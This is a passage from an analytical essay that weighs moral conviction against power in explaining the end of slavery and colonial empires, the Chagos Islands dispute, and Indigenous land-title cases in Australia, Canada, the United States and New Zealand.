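Apprenticeship ended early because abolitionists kept campaigning. They argued that the country had paid £20 million without getting what it paid for. In March 1838, 215 of the 484 MPs who voted supported immediate freedom, against the wishes of both party leaders, and the government gave in after another round of petitions. The apprentices were also increasingly unwilling to work under coercion. The scheme had just two years left for field workers, so a Parliament that wanted only to quieten the public could have let it run out if the protests had stopped.

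France treated Haitians worse than Britain treated the slaves it freed in 1833. Britain made freed slaves bear part of the cost through years of unpaid work for their former owners, but France charged people who had already won their freedom in a war. In 1825 it sent warships to demand 150 million francs for the former colonists in return for recognising Haiti's independence. Haiti agreed, and in 2003 its government asked France to return the money. Even if French rulers had learned that slavery was wrong, they had not accepted that slaves had a right to be free.

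### Antislavery as a reason for conquest

British campaigners first asked their government to end Britain's own part in slavery, but later governments used the same cause to justify force abroad. In 1845 British sailors burned a village on the Gallinas River in West Africa because their commander believed traders were selling slaves there. In 1851 Britain captured Lagos, which Sullivan's *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade* describes as the last centre of the slave trade on that coast. Britain annexed the town ten years later. The British and Foreign Anti-Slavery Society opposed the use of gunboats and recommended peaceful trade instead.

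Kaufmann and Pape deny that Britain suppressed the slave trade in order to build an empire. The naval bases used for the campaign were far from the main sea routes and had almost no other use, and nobody in 1807 could have foreseen that they would help in the partition of Africa in the 1880s. This argument is persuasive about the campaign's origins, but it doesn't excuse what later governments did with the campaign's reputation.

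At the Berlin conference of 1884–5, the powers competing for Africa promised to help suppress slavery there. A few years later European navies blockaded Zanzibar, officially to stop the slave trade, but Portail Esclavage Réunion's *The slave trade* describes the main aim as defeating an anticolonial rebellion. Once in control, colonial governments were sometimes slow to free enslaved people. In the Niger Delta, the British administration passed an ordinance that kept local slavery going (Odijie 2025). African campaigners based in Lagos had to collect testimony and use contacts abroad to make officials act against it.

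The convergence argument needs to account for conquerors who used antislavery, a real moral advance, to justify taking away other people's independence. A convergence theorist can reply that hypocrites borrow only values their audience already holds, so the pretext is evidence that antislavery had spread. That is probably true, but growing concern about slavery also gave the strong a new excuse for another wrong, conquest.

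### Which predictions hold

If the convergence argument is right, the strong will sometimes accept a loss, act before they are forced to, and help people with no leverage. The naval campaign fits the last prediction very well, because captives on the African coast could not vote in Britain, strike or threaten British towns, and the other naval powers were pressing Britain to do less. The 1807 ban is nearly as good evidence, since neither falling profits nor a revolt in a British colony forced it, though the government did need to improve its standing at home. Emancipation in 1833 is weaker evidence, because it followed a major revolt and the owners were paid.

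The power explanation has almost the opposite record. It does not explain why Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807 while the trade was still profitable, and it has trouble explaining the sixty years of naval patrols that followed. But it is good at predicting the terms of reform, which generally gave more to those who could make trouble for Parliament. Owners received compensation, while the people they had enslaved had to work unpaid. Rescued captives had to serve long apprenticeships, and Britain was firm with Brazil but cautious with the United States.

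The part politics played supports the contingency explanation. Brown's work on timing already suggests that an old opinion became useful only with a crisis, and Kaufmann and Pape add that abolitionists then needed luck in finding allies. The economic depression of 1829–31, for example, revived demands for electoral reform, which brought in the Parliament that freed the slaves. Without the depression, abolitionists with the same convictions might have waited much longer for a majority.

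The main limitation of the case is its rarity. Kaufmann and Pape found only one clear example of a state accepting such high costs for a moral cause abroad, and they suspect that concern for foreigners is almost never strong enough to produce such action without a movement for reform at home. If capable societies regularly came to make sacrifices for the weak, there should be more examples. Kaufmann and Pape want historians to examine possible parallels, including some cases of decolonization.

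## Did the colonial powers give up their empires or lose them?

Kaufmann and Pape thought decolonization might include other examples of costly moral action. By the UN's count, 750 million people, nearly a third of the world's population, lived in dependent territories in 1945. Most of them became independent in the three decades after the Second World War, the period Jansen and Osterhammel treat as the decisive phase in *Decolonization* (2017). Huemer believes Britain had the power to keep its empire and gave it up for moral reasons. If he is right, we would expect Britain to have left colonies it could still hold, and to have fought less than other empires did to keep its colonies.

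The table compares six withdrawals. The death tolls are rough, and historians still dispute most of them.

| Colony and date of independence | Length of fighting | Deaths | What changed before withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| India (Britain, 1947) | No war of independence, but a mass revolt in 1942 | About 1,000 in 1942 by the official count; between 200,000 and 2 million in the partition of 1947 | Naval mutiny and religious violence in 1946; large British debts |
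| Indonesia (Netherlands, 1949) | 4 years | About 100,000 Indonesians and 5,000 Dutch soldiers | The United States threatened to cut off aid |
| Indochina (France, 1954) | Nearly 8 years | Probably more than 400,000, including at least 75,000 on the French side | Vietnamese forces defeated the French at Dien Bien Phu |
| Algeria (France, 1962) | More than 7 years | 250,000 to 400,000 Algerians by many historians' estimates, 1.5 million by the Algerian government's; about 25,000 French soldiers | A new French constitution and president in 1958 |
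| Kenya (Britain, 1963) | 4 years, with emergency rule for 7 | More than 11,000 rebels by the official count and over 20,000 by some historians'; 32 settlers | Guards killed 11 detainees at Hola camp in 1959; a new colonial secretary took office |
| Angola, Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique (Portugal, 1974–75) | Up to 13 years | At least tens of thousands of Africans; 8,000 to 9,000 soldiers on the Portuguese side | Army officers overthrew the dictatorship in Lisbon |

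Britain looks the least violent of the four, though it also fought in Malaya, Cyprus and Aden.

### India and Kenya

In August 1942 the Indian National Congress called on Britain to leave at once. The government jailed Gandhi and the party's other leaders. When crowds attacked railways and police stations, it sent more than fifty battalions against them. Gandhi spent 21 months in detention, and Huemer is surely right that Genghis Khan would have killed him. But the British put down the revolt. Their conscience seems to have affected how they treated Gandhi more than whether they were willing to leave.

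Britain could not have done the same so easily five years later. It had borrowed so heavily during the war that it owed India about £1.3 billion. In February 1946 some 20,000 Indian sailors mutinied, and ministers could no longer assume that Indian troops would fire on Indian crowds. The viceroy, Lord Wavell, warned that British control would not last beyond the spring of 1948. When Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, objected to the planned withdrawal in January 1947, Prime Minister Clement Attlee replied that his letter offered no practical alternative and asked him for one.

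Attlee had supported Indian self-government for years, so his beliefs and his difficulties both gave him reason to leave, and we can't tell from India which mattered more. But the way Britain left shows that it was not prepared to risk much to keep Indians alive. It brought independence forward by ten months, to August 1947, and its remaining troops had orders to stay out of the partition violence except to protect British lives.

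Kenya is a better test because Britain won there. By the end of 1956 the army had defeated the Mau Mau, a movement mainly of Kikuyu people, whose land white settlers had taken. Conscience did not stop the authorities from hanging over 1,000 men, moving about a million people into guarded villages, and holding at least 80,000 in camps where guards tortured many of them. Britain paid some survivors in 2013.

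The Mau Mau rebellion may have had more influence after its defeat. In March 1959 guards at the Hola detention camp in Kenya beat eleven detainees to death, and officials at first blamed the deaths on drinking water. Enoch Powell, on the right of the Conservative Party, attacked his own government in the Commons and insisted that Britain could not apply one standard in Africa and another at home. Early in 1960 the new colonial secretary, Iain Macleod, accepted that Kenya would have African majority rule. Almost nobody had expected this so soon, and the rebels could not have forced it.

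Macleod later explained that any slower policy would have led to terrible bloodshed in Africa. His reason was both moral and practical, since British soldiers would have done some of the killing and dying. The government had already decided to end conscription, and ministers could see in Algeria what a longer war would be like. They also looked after the settlers. In Kenya, Africans got back part of the settlers' land by buying it through schemes that relied heavily on loans Kenyans had to repay. In 1833 the Commons had refused to make freed slaves pay for their own release in that way.

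### Exhaustion, money and foreign pressure

Exhaustion after the Second World War explains much of Britain's withdrawal from India, but it does not explain the other empires' conduct well. The Netherlands had just come through five years of German occupation, yet it sent more than 100,000 soldiers to Indonesia. France, also recently occupied, fought wars in its colonies for most of the period from 1946 to 1962. Portugal, which had stayed neutral in the war, was the poorest of the four colonial powers and held on to its empire the longest.

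The cost of empire is a stronger explanation, provided one also asks why the cost rose. *Colonialism on the Cheap* (Cogneau, Dupraz and colleagues, 2024) uses French budgets and loan records to calculate what the state spent on most of its empire from 1833 to 1962. Spending averaged 1.3% of national income a year, and 82% of it was military. The annual average rose from 0.62% of national income in 1920–39 to 3.18% in 1946–62, of which 2.55 percentage points were military. At the height of the wars in Indochina and Algeria, the empire accounted for up to 16% of central government spending.

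The historian Jacques Marseille argued that the colonies were a burden because France kept sending them capital. Cogneau and colleagues find that little capital went there. The empire became expensive mainly because its people fought to leave it. The Portuguese figures are similar, with military spending on the empire averaging 3.5% of national income from 1960 to 1974. This is good evidence for Fanon's claim that rebels can win by making it too costly for an army to stay. Cost and resistance are therefore not rival explanations, because most of the cost came from resistance.

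French West Africa is different because it had no war of independence and cost France very little. Huillery (2014), in *The Black Man's Burden*, calculates that it took 0.29% of French public spending. Opalo, in *Africans Covered 98% of the Cost of Administering Colonial French West Africa*, notes that this is an average for 1844 to 1957. Only 0.05 percentage points of the 0.29% went on development. France supplied about 2% of the colony's revenue and Africans paid nearly all the rest, much of which went on French officials' salaries. Yet by the end of 1960 France had given up the whole federation.

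Averaged over more than a century, the French empire cost little, but outside Algeria and Indochina it became more expensive near the end. Its cost there rose from 0.39% of French national income between the wars to 0.69% after 1945, as France began to pay for roads, ports and clinics in the hope of keeping African loyalty. This rise weakens the support Huemer could draw from a powerful state giving up cheap colonies without a war.

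France made its colonial subjects citizens in 1946, and African unions and politicians used that status to demand French wages and family benefits. France could easily afford to rule West Africa, but it was unwilling to pay for equality there. The historian Frederick Cooper argues that French officials came to see self-government as a way out of these demands.

American pressure was sometimes decisive. After a Dutch offensive in December 1948, the United States suspended aid meant for the Dutch authorities in Indonesia, and members of Congress threatened to cut off aid to the Netherlands itself. The Dutch transferred sovereignty within a year. In 1956 the United States made Britain abandon its invasion of Egypt by refusing to support the pound.

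But American policy was not consistently anticolonial. Washington turned firmly against the Dutch only after the Indonesian republic had crushed a Communist uprising. By 1954 it was paying most of the cost of France's war in Indochina, and it stayed on good terms with Portugal, which let it use an air base in the Azores. Cogneau and colleagues note that American grants covered about 17% of French civil spending on the colonies between 1947 and 1952. The Soviet Union had its own reasons for arming and training anticolonial movements. *Rethinking the End of Empire* therefore explains decolonization entirely through great powers and self-interested local elites.

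### Who could block a withdrawal

Settlers help explain why France fought so much harder for Algeria than Britain did for Kenya. Nearly a million Europeans lived in Algeria, about a tenth of the population, compared with around 60,000 in Kenya, less than 1%. In 1925 Europeans made up 9% of the population of French North Africa and received 49% of its income, according to an estimate that Cogneau and colleagues cite. Settlers in Algeria also elected members of the French parliament.

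In *Ending Empire*, the political scientist Hendrik Spruyt argues that where power is fragmented, a hard-line minority has more chances to veto concessions, which makes war more likely. A British cabinet with a majority in the Commons could disappoint Kenya's settlers and survive. France's Fourth Republic, by contrast, had more than twenty governments in twelve years. They were coalitions that a small party could bring down, and they had poor control over the army.

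In May 1958 settlers and officers in Algiers rebelled, and the Fourth Republic collapsed. Charles de Gaulle returned to power under a new constitution that made the president much stronger. In January 1961 he asked voters to approve self-determination for Algeria, and 75% did. He then survived an attempted coup by four generals. By then the French army had largely beaten the Algerian rebels in the field, so France, like Britain in Kenya, left a colony where it was winning the war.

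Portugal had neither free elections nor a parliament that could force a change of policy. Spruyt (1997) observes in *The End of Empires* that an authoritarian government can serve groups that profit from empire and spread the costs over people who have no vote. That describes Portugal well until April 1974, when officers tired of fighting the colonial wars overthrew the regime.

If Spruyt is right, Britain's better record owes a good deal to its parliamentary system. French priests and intellectuals denounced torture in Algeria for years, and it would be hard to show that they had less conscience than British critics of Hola, but they had to influence a state in which their opponents could block almost anything. However, the theory assumes that someone in government wanted to make concessions. It explains delay and war better than it explains why ministers in several countries came to want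 withdrawal at about the same time.

### The timing across all colonies

The sociologist David Strang used event-history analysis to study when colonies became independent. In this method, a researcher calculates the share of remaining colonies that become independent in each period. For example, if 50 colonies are left at the start of a year and 5 become independent during it, the rate for that year is 10%.

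Strang (1991), in *Global Patterns of Decolonization, 1500-1987*, found almost no relationship between how long a colony had been under foreign rule and how likely it was to become independent. Colonial officials often said that they were preparing their subjects for self-government, but if that had been the main cause of independence, older colonies should have been more likely to leave. The rate of decolonization varied greatly with the historical period. Strang concludes that the causes lay mostly outside the individual colony, and points to the presence of a dominant world power, the rise of anticolonial argument, and the way independence in one place made it more likely elsewhere.

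This diffusion is evidence against the idea of patient preparation, but it doesn't show whether conscience or power drove the withdrawals. When Ghana became independent in 1957, other Africans could see that independence was possible, which strengthened their demands. British voters could also see that it was normal, which may have changed what they thought was right. Diffusion also means that the withdrawals are not independent observations, a problem that the worldwide ban on slavery raised too.

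Strang's other work gives belief a more definite role. In *The Inner Incompatibility of Empire and Nation*, he argues that popular sovereignty made empire harder to justify. A king can rule many peoples on the same terms, but a government that claims its authority from the people has to explain why some of those it governs have no say. Britain and France had also built colonial legislatures where colonial subjects could raise this question. In *British and French political institutions and the patterning of decolonization*, a 1994 chapter, he adds that such governments were unwilling to make the colonised full members and found it unappealing to crush movements that had borrowed political ideas from them.

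This is close to Singer's account, in which people widen their concern because others demand consistency from them. But a colonial power could become consistent either by treating its subjects as equal citizens or by no longer governing them. Equal citizenship for Algerians would have given France millions of new voters with a claim on its welfare state. De Gaulle told his colleague Alain Peyrefitte in 1959 that if all Algerians became French, his village, Colombey-les-Deux-Églises, would have to be renamed Colombey-les-Deux-Mosquées.

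Until then French governments had insisted that Algeria was part of France. Spruyt, drawing on the political scientist Ian Lustick, points out that people who believe this don't ask whether the territory is worth keeping, just as a French government wouldn't ask that about Burgundy. Spruyt writes that an empire can break up once its centre recognises "the difference and the otherness" of those who want to leave. A person may support a people's independence because he accepts them as equals or because he doesn't want them as fellow citizens, and the second motive doesn't extend the moral circle.

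### How colonial rule lost its legitimacy

The best case that moral argument helped end colonialism begins with how complete the change was. Earlier empires had often been exhausted, bankrupt or beaten, but another empire usually took over their territory. The United States took the Philippines from Spain in 1898, and the victors of the First World War divided Germany's colonies among themselves. After 1945 the great powers still competed for influence, but they rarely claimed the right to rule the territories that others had left. The political scientist Neta Crawford argues in *Argument and Change in World Politics* (2002) that costs and defeats can explain the fall of particular empires, but not the end of colonialism as an accepted practice.

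Her explanation is a long series of ethical arguments, many of them made by people who wanted only to reform colonial rule. Critics of forced labour established that rulers owed something to the people they ruled. When the victors took over Germany's colonies, they agreed to hold them as "mandates" and report on them to the League of Nations, which the inhabitants could petition. The mandates did not free anyone immediately, but colonial governments now had to justify themselves in public, and critics could hold them to what they had said.

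The political scientist Robert Jackson, whose 1993 essay Spruyt cites, finds his best evidence in the weakness of many new states. Some had hardly any army, revenue or trained officials. They became independent, and have stayed so, largely because other governments recognise their right to independence. If strength alone decided which places became independent, these should have remained colonies the longest.

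This is a serious problem for the power explanation, but less serious than it first appears, because many of the weakest colonies were also the least valuable. Their rulers lost little by giving them up, and rival powers could make trouble for anyone who held on. Jackson has stronger evidence from the period since independence. Several former colonies have been unable to govern or defend themselves, and their former rulers have sometimes sent troops but have not tried to recolonize them.

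Both accounts lead to Resolution 1514, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 14 December 1960 by 89 votes to 0, with 9 abstentions. The Assembly declared that foreign subjugation denied people their fundamental human rights, and that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparation "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". Colonial powers had used that pretext for decades.

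The abstainers were Australia, Belgium, the Dominican Republic, France, Portugal, South Africa, Spain, Britain and the United States. Most of them still ruled other peoples. President Eisenhower had the American delegation abstain at the request of Britain's prime minister, Harold Macmillan. Even Portugal, which was about to fight for 13 years to keep its colonies, did not vote against. That suggests governments found it embarrassing to defend colonial rule openly, although a state gives up very little by abstaining on a resolution that nobody can enforce.

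The vote also reflected a change in who had power at the UN. The organisation had 51 members in 1945 and 99 by the end of 1960. Seventeen countries that had been under colonial rule in 1945 joined that autumn, all but one of them African, and 43 African and Asian states sponsored the resolution. The new members helped make the majority so large, but they did not decide the result, since nobody voted against the resolution.

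A convergence theorist could answer that the votes mattered only because governments cared what the Assembly thought, as the US government cared about foreign opinion in the *Brown* case. Former colonies gained the power to embarrass their old rulers, and that power depended on a widely shared belief that colonial rule was shameful.

### Telling conscience from incapacity

A colonial power that leaves only because it is losing has no choice. France in northern Vietnam and Britain in India came close to this. Britain in Kenya and France in Algeria did not, because their armies were winning. But a government can win one war and still doubt that keeping the colony is worth another. A state that could stay may therefore leave because it thinks staying isn't worthwhile or because it thinks staying is wrong.

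Private records are the obvious place to look for evidence of whether the colonial powers gave up their empires or lost them. In 1957 Macmillan asked officials for something like a profit and loss account of each colony, and they reported that the economic gains and losses were about even. He was clearly thinking about Britain's interests, but the answer gave him no strong economic reason to leave. The records are incomplete because departing British officials burned files that might embarrass the government and shipped others home. In 2011 the Foreign Office admitted that it still had thousands of the shipped files.

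The places the colonial powers chose to keep are more informative about their motives than the written record. If they withdrew out of conscience, the exceptions should follow the wishes of the inhabitants, and if they withdrew out of self-interest, the exceptions should follow military or economic value. Gibraltar fits both explanations, since it is a naval base whose people want to remain British. Other cases point more clearly to self-interest. Britain kept two military bases when Cyprus became independent. France negotiated the right to keep using its test sites in the Algerian Sahara, and exploded nuclear weapons there until 1966. Britain's most revealing exception was in the Indian Ocean.

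### The Chagos Islands

On 8 November 1965, less than five years after Resolution 1514, Britain detached the Chagos Islands from its colony of Mauritius and made them part of a new colony, as the UK government (2025) recounts in its memorandum on the present treaty. Britain wanted to let the United States build a base on the largest island, Diego Garcia. In 1966 a Foreign Office official dismissed the islanders as "some few Tarzans or Men Fridays". Mauritius became independent in 1968 without the islands. Britain removed as many as 2,000 people from them in the 1960s and 1970s, according to ABC News' *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos* (2026).

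The islanders could not threaten Britain, so for decades the power explanation correctly predicted that they would get little. Mauritius had more leverage because it could ask other states for their votes. The General Assembly requested an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice. In February 2019 the judges found, by 13 votes to 1, that Britain had not lawfully completed the decolonization of Mauritius and should end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible. They relied heavily on Resolution 1514. That May the Assembly voted 116 to 6 that Britain should leave within six months, but Britain stayed.

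Britain signed a treaty with Mauritius on 22 May 2025. Mauritius would have sovereignty over all the Chagos Islands, and Britain would keep control of Diego Garcia for at least 99 years. ABC News reports that Britain would pay at least £120 million a year for this. In the treaty, the two governments acknowledge "the wrongs of the past" (Feikert-Ahalt 2025, Law Library of Congress). Chagossians would get a trust fund and could resettle the islands other than Diego Garcia, according to a ministerial statement (Hansard 2025).

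British ministers have given security, not conscience, as their reason for signing the Chagos agreement. In a written answer in September 2026, recorded in UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026), a minister called long-term control and security of Diego Garcia "the entire basis" for the agreement. The government feared that international courts might rule against British sovereignty and make the base hard to operate. Policy Exchange's *Why the UK should not cede the Chagos Islands to Mauritius* contends that ministers exaggerated this danger. If that is right, Britain offered to give up territory and pay rent because of legal opinions it could have kept ignoring. That would suggest international norms have more influence than the power explanation allows, even though ministers cited security.

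The treaty has not come into force. President Trump's administration first welcomed it, but in January 2026 Trump called it an act of "great stupidity". Britain needs American consent because the transfer would require amending a 1966 treaty between the two countries, allAfrica reported in April, when the British government shelved its bill. The bill lapsed in May. The Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) links the American reversal to disputes over Greenland and over the use of Diego Garcia to attack Iran, neither of which concerned the rights of Mauritians or Chagossians.

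In September Britain's defence secretary said that the deal could not go ahead without American support, though Santos (2026), in *Chagos Islands Deal Review*, stresses that it is not legally dead. According to Anadolu Agency's *British premier seeks to ‘recast’ UK-Mauritius deal over Chagos Islands* (2026), by November the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to "recast the arrangement", and he and the Mauritian prime minister had agreed to work on a shared plan by the end of the year. If Britain handed over the islands despite American opposition, it would risk its most important alliance to meet a legal obligation that nobody can enforce. That would be much better evidence for Huemer's view than anything Britain has done in the dispute so far.

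Sincere concern for the people Britain removed might also mean asking them what they want. A rival bill in the House of Lords would require a referendum of Chagossians before any transfer, though its sponsor also wants to keep Diego Garcia British whatever the result. In October a Foreign Office minister rejected the referendum. The Lords have put off the bill's next stage until 2027, according to allAfrica's *L'offensive parlementaire contre l'accord avec le pays reportée à 2027* (2026).

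## Can small peoples without leverage win back land in court?

According to the power explanation, people who can't hurt the strong, and have no ally who can, get nothing of value. The Chagossians fitted that prediction for decades. Indigenous peoples in Australia and Canada should fit it too, since they make up about 4% and 5% of the population and have no army. Yet since the 1970s judges in both countries have ruled that some of them hold title to land the state had treated as its own. These are the hardest rulings to reconcile with the power explanation, provided that the land was worth something and the rulings lasted once they became expensive.

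The Meriam people, who have probably never numbered more than 1,000, live on the Murray Islands in the Torres Strait, which cover about nine square kilometres. Eddie Mabo and four other islanders began their land claim on 20 May 1982, according to HURIGHTS OSAKA's *Australia* (1992). In 1985, while the case was still in court, Queensland's parliament passed a law abolishing whatever title they had. The High Court struck down that law in 1988, by four votes to three, because it conflicted with the federal Racial Discrimination Act. Mabo died in January 1992, and that June six of the seven judges found for the islanders.

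### From occupation to title

Justice Gerard Brennan wrote the leading judgment in the High Court of Australia's *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)* (1992). Courts in Canada and New Zealand use broadly similar reasoning, though their tests differ in detail.

Claimants have to prove that their people held the land under their own laws before the colonisers took over. The Meriam had excellent evidence. They were devoted gardeners whose plots passed from father to son, and an official reported in 1882 that they refused to sell land at any price.

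The court then had to decide what happened to those rights when Britain claimed the territory. Queensland argued that the Crown had owned every acre since 1 August 1879, the day it annexed the islands. Brennan thought this confused sovereignty with ownership. Sovereignty gave the Crown what lawyers call radical title, a power to grant land to others or take it for public use, but it didn't make the Crown the owner of land that people already held. The older rule had treated inhabited country as legally empty because its people were supposedly too primitive to have property. Brennan rejected that rule because it seriously offended equality before the law. He also held that no Australian court could question the annexation itself, so the islanders could win a right to their land only by accepting Queensland's power over it.

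Claimants must also show that they have kept their connection with the land. Their laws and customs may change over time, but the title ends if the group stops observing them or its last member dies.

Finally, native title is extinguished wherever a government has validly granted the land to someone else or used it in a way incompatible with the original holders' rights. Brennan held that a freehold grant or a lease ends native title, but a permit to prospect for minerals or a national park may not. The official who signs the grant need not intend to end the title or even know that anyone lives there.

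On the Murray Islands, Queensland leased two acres to the London Missionary Society in 1882, and the Meriam lost their title to them. In 1931 it leased two of the three islands to two businessmen for a sardine factory. The factory had closed by 1938, but Brennan thought the lease, if valid, had extinguished native title to both islands, so he left them out of his declaration.

### Why the most dispossessed recover least

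These rules favour peoples whom settlers mostly left alone. Around Sydney and Melbourne, governments granted away nearly all the land long ago. Brennan wrote that Aboriginal people lost their land "parcel by parcel, to make way for expanding colonial settlement". None of those parcels can now be claimed under native title.

The test of connection has a similar effect, because a people can lose its claim if settlers dispossessed it so thoroughly that it stopped observing its traditional laws. The Yorta Yorta, whose country lies along the Murray River in the farmed south-east, lost their case in 1998 and their final appeal in 2002. The trial judge found that their ancestors had stopped observing those laws by the late 19th century. His evidence included an 1881 petition in which Aboriginal people asked the governor for land because settlers had taken theirs. He also gave weight to the memoirs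 of Edward Curr, one of those settlers.

Such rules could shut out many peoples in the United States. In a 2021 study in *Science*, the sociologist Justin Farrell and colleagues compared the historical lands of several hundred tribes with the land they hold now, and estimated a total loss of 98.9%. About 42% of the tribes have no land that the federal or a state government recognises, and the rest hold on average 2.6% of their former area. Their present land also has more days of extreme heat than their historical land and is less likely to lie above oil or gas. Farrell and colleagues worked from written records, so they could not count peoples who disappeared before anyone mapped them.

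Brennan openly limited what he would do for the dispossessed, writing that before overturning an unjust rule, a court must ask whether the disturbance would be out of proportion to the benefit. The judges left existing freehold intact, so no homeowner lost anything. Four of the seven also rejected compensation for land that governments had already granted away, except where the Racial Discrimination Act applied. In 1993 the federal parliament passed the Native Title Act. According to the Australian government archive Founding Docs, the act let Indigenous people throughout the country claim unalienated land.

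Australian politicians became less generous when the rule looked likely to apply to more land. In 1996 the High Court decided that native title could survive on pastoral leases, the grazing land that covered about 40% of the country. The graziers' rights prevailed wherever the two conflicted, but the deputy prime minister, Tim Fischer, still promised "bucket-loads of extinguishment". In 1998 the government amended the Act to confirm that many leases had extinguished native title and to weaken the right to negotiate. The power explanation would predict this, though the government left most of the new title in place.

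### Canada since *Calder*

The Nisga'a of northern British Columbia went to court over their land in 1967. Two years later Pierre Trudeau's government rejected Aboriginal land claims as too vague to be worth pursuing. The Nisga'a lost in the lower courts but kept appealing, and in *Calder* (1973) six of the seven judges on the Supreme Court accepted that their title had once existed in law. Justice Wilfred Judson wrote that when settlers came, "the Indians were there, organized in societies and occupying the land". The six split evenly on whether colonial land laws had since extinguished the title. The seventh judge ruled against the Nisga'a because they lacked permission to sue the province, so they lost by four to three.

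Trudeau changed his policy that August and agreed to negotiate. He led a minority government by then, and the opposition parties supported the claims. The treaty took effect 27 years later, in 2000, and gave the Nisga'a about 2,000 square kilometres, roughly 8% of their claim.

*Calder* also gave small peoples leverage. In November 1973 a Quebec judge stopped work on a vast hydroelectric project because Cree and Inuit hunters might have rights to the land. An appeal court let the work resume about a week later, but Quebec now had a reason to settle, and in 1975 the Cree and Inuit signed an agreement worth C$225 million. Governments that negotiate after losing in court may just want to build dams without delay. But this leverage came from *Calder*, so it can't explain why the judges in that case ruled as they did.

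In *Tsilhqot'in Nation v British Columbia* (2014), Canada's Supreme Court declared Aboriginal title to a specific area for the first time. The Tsilhqot'in, about 3,000 people in the province's interior, had objected to logging. British Columbia argued that a semi-nomadic people could have title only to places they had used intensively, such as village sites and fishing rocks. The judges unanimously rejected this argument and declared title to more than 1,700 square kilometres. They considered whether the Tsilhqot'in had used the land regularly and kept others out when Britain asserted sovereignty in 1846, taking into account how people could live on that land.

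A court that wanted to concede as little as it respectably could would have accepted British Columbia's argument, as the province's appeal court had done. But the Tsilhqot'in had already dropped privately owned land from their claim, and few other people wanted to live on the rest. Their title is also limited. They hold it as a group, can sell the land only to the Crown, and may not use it in ways that would deprive future generations of it. The government can override their wishes for a sufficiently important public purpose, if it consults them and does no more harm than the purpose justifies.

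### Old treaties and small payments

The Lakota and other Sioux peoples won compensation for South Dakota's Black Hills in 1980 but refused it. An 1868 treaty had reserved the hills for them and required three-quarters of their adult men to sign any later cession. After prospectors found gold, Congress cut off rations to the Sioux until they agreed to sell. Only about a tenth of the men signed, but Congress took the land in 1877 anyway. In *United States v. Sioux Nation*, the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million, the land's value in 1877, plus 5% annual interest.

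The method of calculating interest mattered more than the valuation. With simple interest, which earns nothing on past interest, the award came to

$17.1 million × (1 + 0.05 × 103) ≈ $105 million.

Compounding at the same rate would have produced

$17.1 million × 1.05¹⁰³ ≈ $2.6 billion.

The tribes wanted the Black Hills back, and most of the land there was still federally owned. The tribes have left the money in a government account, where it has grown to well over $1 billion. Many tribal members live in some of the poorest counties in the United States, so their refusal to take the money is strong evidence that it was not an adequate substitute for the land.

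The Sioux had a right to compensation because Congress had recognised their title by treaty. They got that treaty after fighting the US Army until it abandoned its forts along a trail through their hunting grounds. In 1955 the Supreme Court refused compensation to the Tee-Hit-Ton, a small group in Alaska whose title Congress had never recognised. The judges who ruled for the Sioux in 1980 may have been following principle, but the rights they enforced reflected the military threat the Sioux had posed in 1868.

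Māori also have a treaty, the Treaty of Waitangi, which many of their chiefs signed with Britain in 1840, when Māori greatly outnumbered the settlers. It promised them continued possession of their lands, but the Crown later confiscated or bought most of the land. Since the 1990s the Crown has negotiated settlements with individual tribes. The Waikato-Tainui settlement of 1995 was worth NZ$170 million, or 1.4% of the estimated $12 billion lost. A common estimate is that settlements return 1–2% of what the claimants lost.

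In 1994, before it had decided how much it owed, New Zealand's government proposed a limit of $1 billion for all historical claims, based on what it could afford. It later gave up the formal limit, but the early settlements set the scale for those that followed. Since 1993 the tribunal that hears the claims has generally had no power to recommend the return of private land. The settlements usually include an apology, and some tribes have invested the money very successfully, but they accepted these terms because the Crown offered nothing better.

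### How much land, and who else wanted it

The table gives approximate figures. They count different kinds of right, so they are useful only for rough comparison.

| Country | Indigenous share of population | Land under recognised rights | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 4% | About half the country, with exclusive rights to about a quarter | Native title holders can negotiate over mining but usually can't veto it |
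| Canada | 5% | About 6% owned under modern treaties; reserves cover well under 1% | Governments can override Aboriginal title if they can justify it |
| New Zealand | 18% | About 5% is Māori freehold land | Many blocks have hundreds of owners, which makes them hard to use |
| United States | Up to 3% | 2–3%, mostly reservations | The federal government holds most of it in trust |

Political influence does not determine how much land a people keeps or recovers. Māori are nearly a fifth of New Zealand's voters and have had reserved seats in parliament since 1867. Aboriginal Australians have far less influence, but they have rights over a far larger share of their country. This is mainly because Australia had much more land that farmers and developers didn't want. Most of the land where Aboriginal rights are recognised is desert or tropical savanna, far from the cities where most Indigenous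 Australians now live.

This is good evidence that the strong concede when they lose little by it. It doesn't explain why they conceded at all, because Queensland would have lost almost nothing by keeping the Murray Islands, and the Meriam had no way to punish it. Foreign opinion put some pressure on Australia, and Brennan mentioned the expectations of the international community, but no country was threatening Australia over nine square kilometres of garden land. Many Australians had also come to think the old law shameful. In a 1967 referendum, more than 90% of voters had supported removing two provisions of the constitution that singled out Aboriginal people.

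The judges sacrificed little themselves, since they had secure jobs and the losses from their decisions would fall on other people. A ruling is therefore good evidence of what the judges believed but weak evidence that their society was willing to make sacrifices. Governments fought nearly every one of these claims and then mostly obeyed when they lost. Some of that obedience was self-interested, because the majority relies on the same courts to protect its own property. The judges extended to Indigenous people a rule that settlers already valued for themselves, which is the kind of demand for consistency that Singer and Hopster describe.

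### Paying for land already taken

Courts have recently begun to make recognition more expensive. One dispute concerns the Gove Peninsula in Australia's Northern Territory, home of the Yolngu people. In 1971 a judge found that the Yolngu had a system of law but held that Australian law did not recognise their title, so they could not stop a bauxite mine. According to LSJ's *Native title older and deeper than the Constitution*, their defeat prompted an inquiry that led to the Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Act of 1976, under which the government began returning land. This does support the convergence argument, because parliament acted for people who had just lost in court. Most of the land had not been sold or leased, though, so few settlers had to give anything up.

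In March 2025 the High Court ruled on another claim from the peninsula, *Commonwealth v Yunupingu*. Several groups sought compensation for mining leases and other acts affecting about 230 square kilometres. The constitution lets the federal parliament acquire property only on "just terms", and in 1969 the High Court had held that this guarantee didn't apply to laws for governing the territories. The 2025 judgment overruled that decision.

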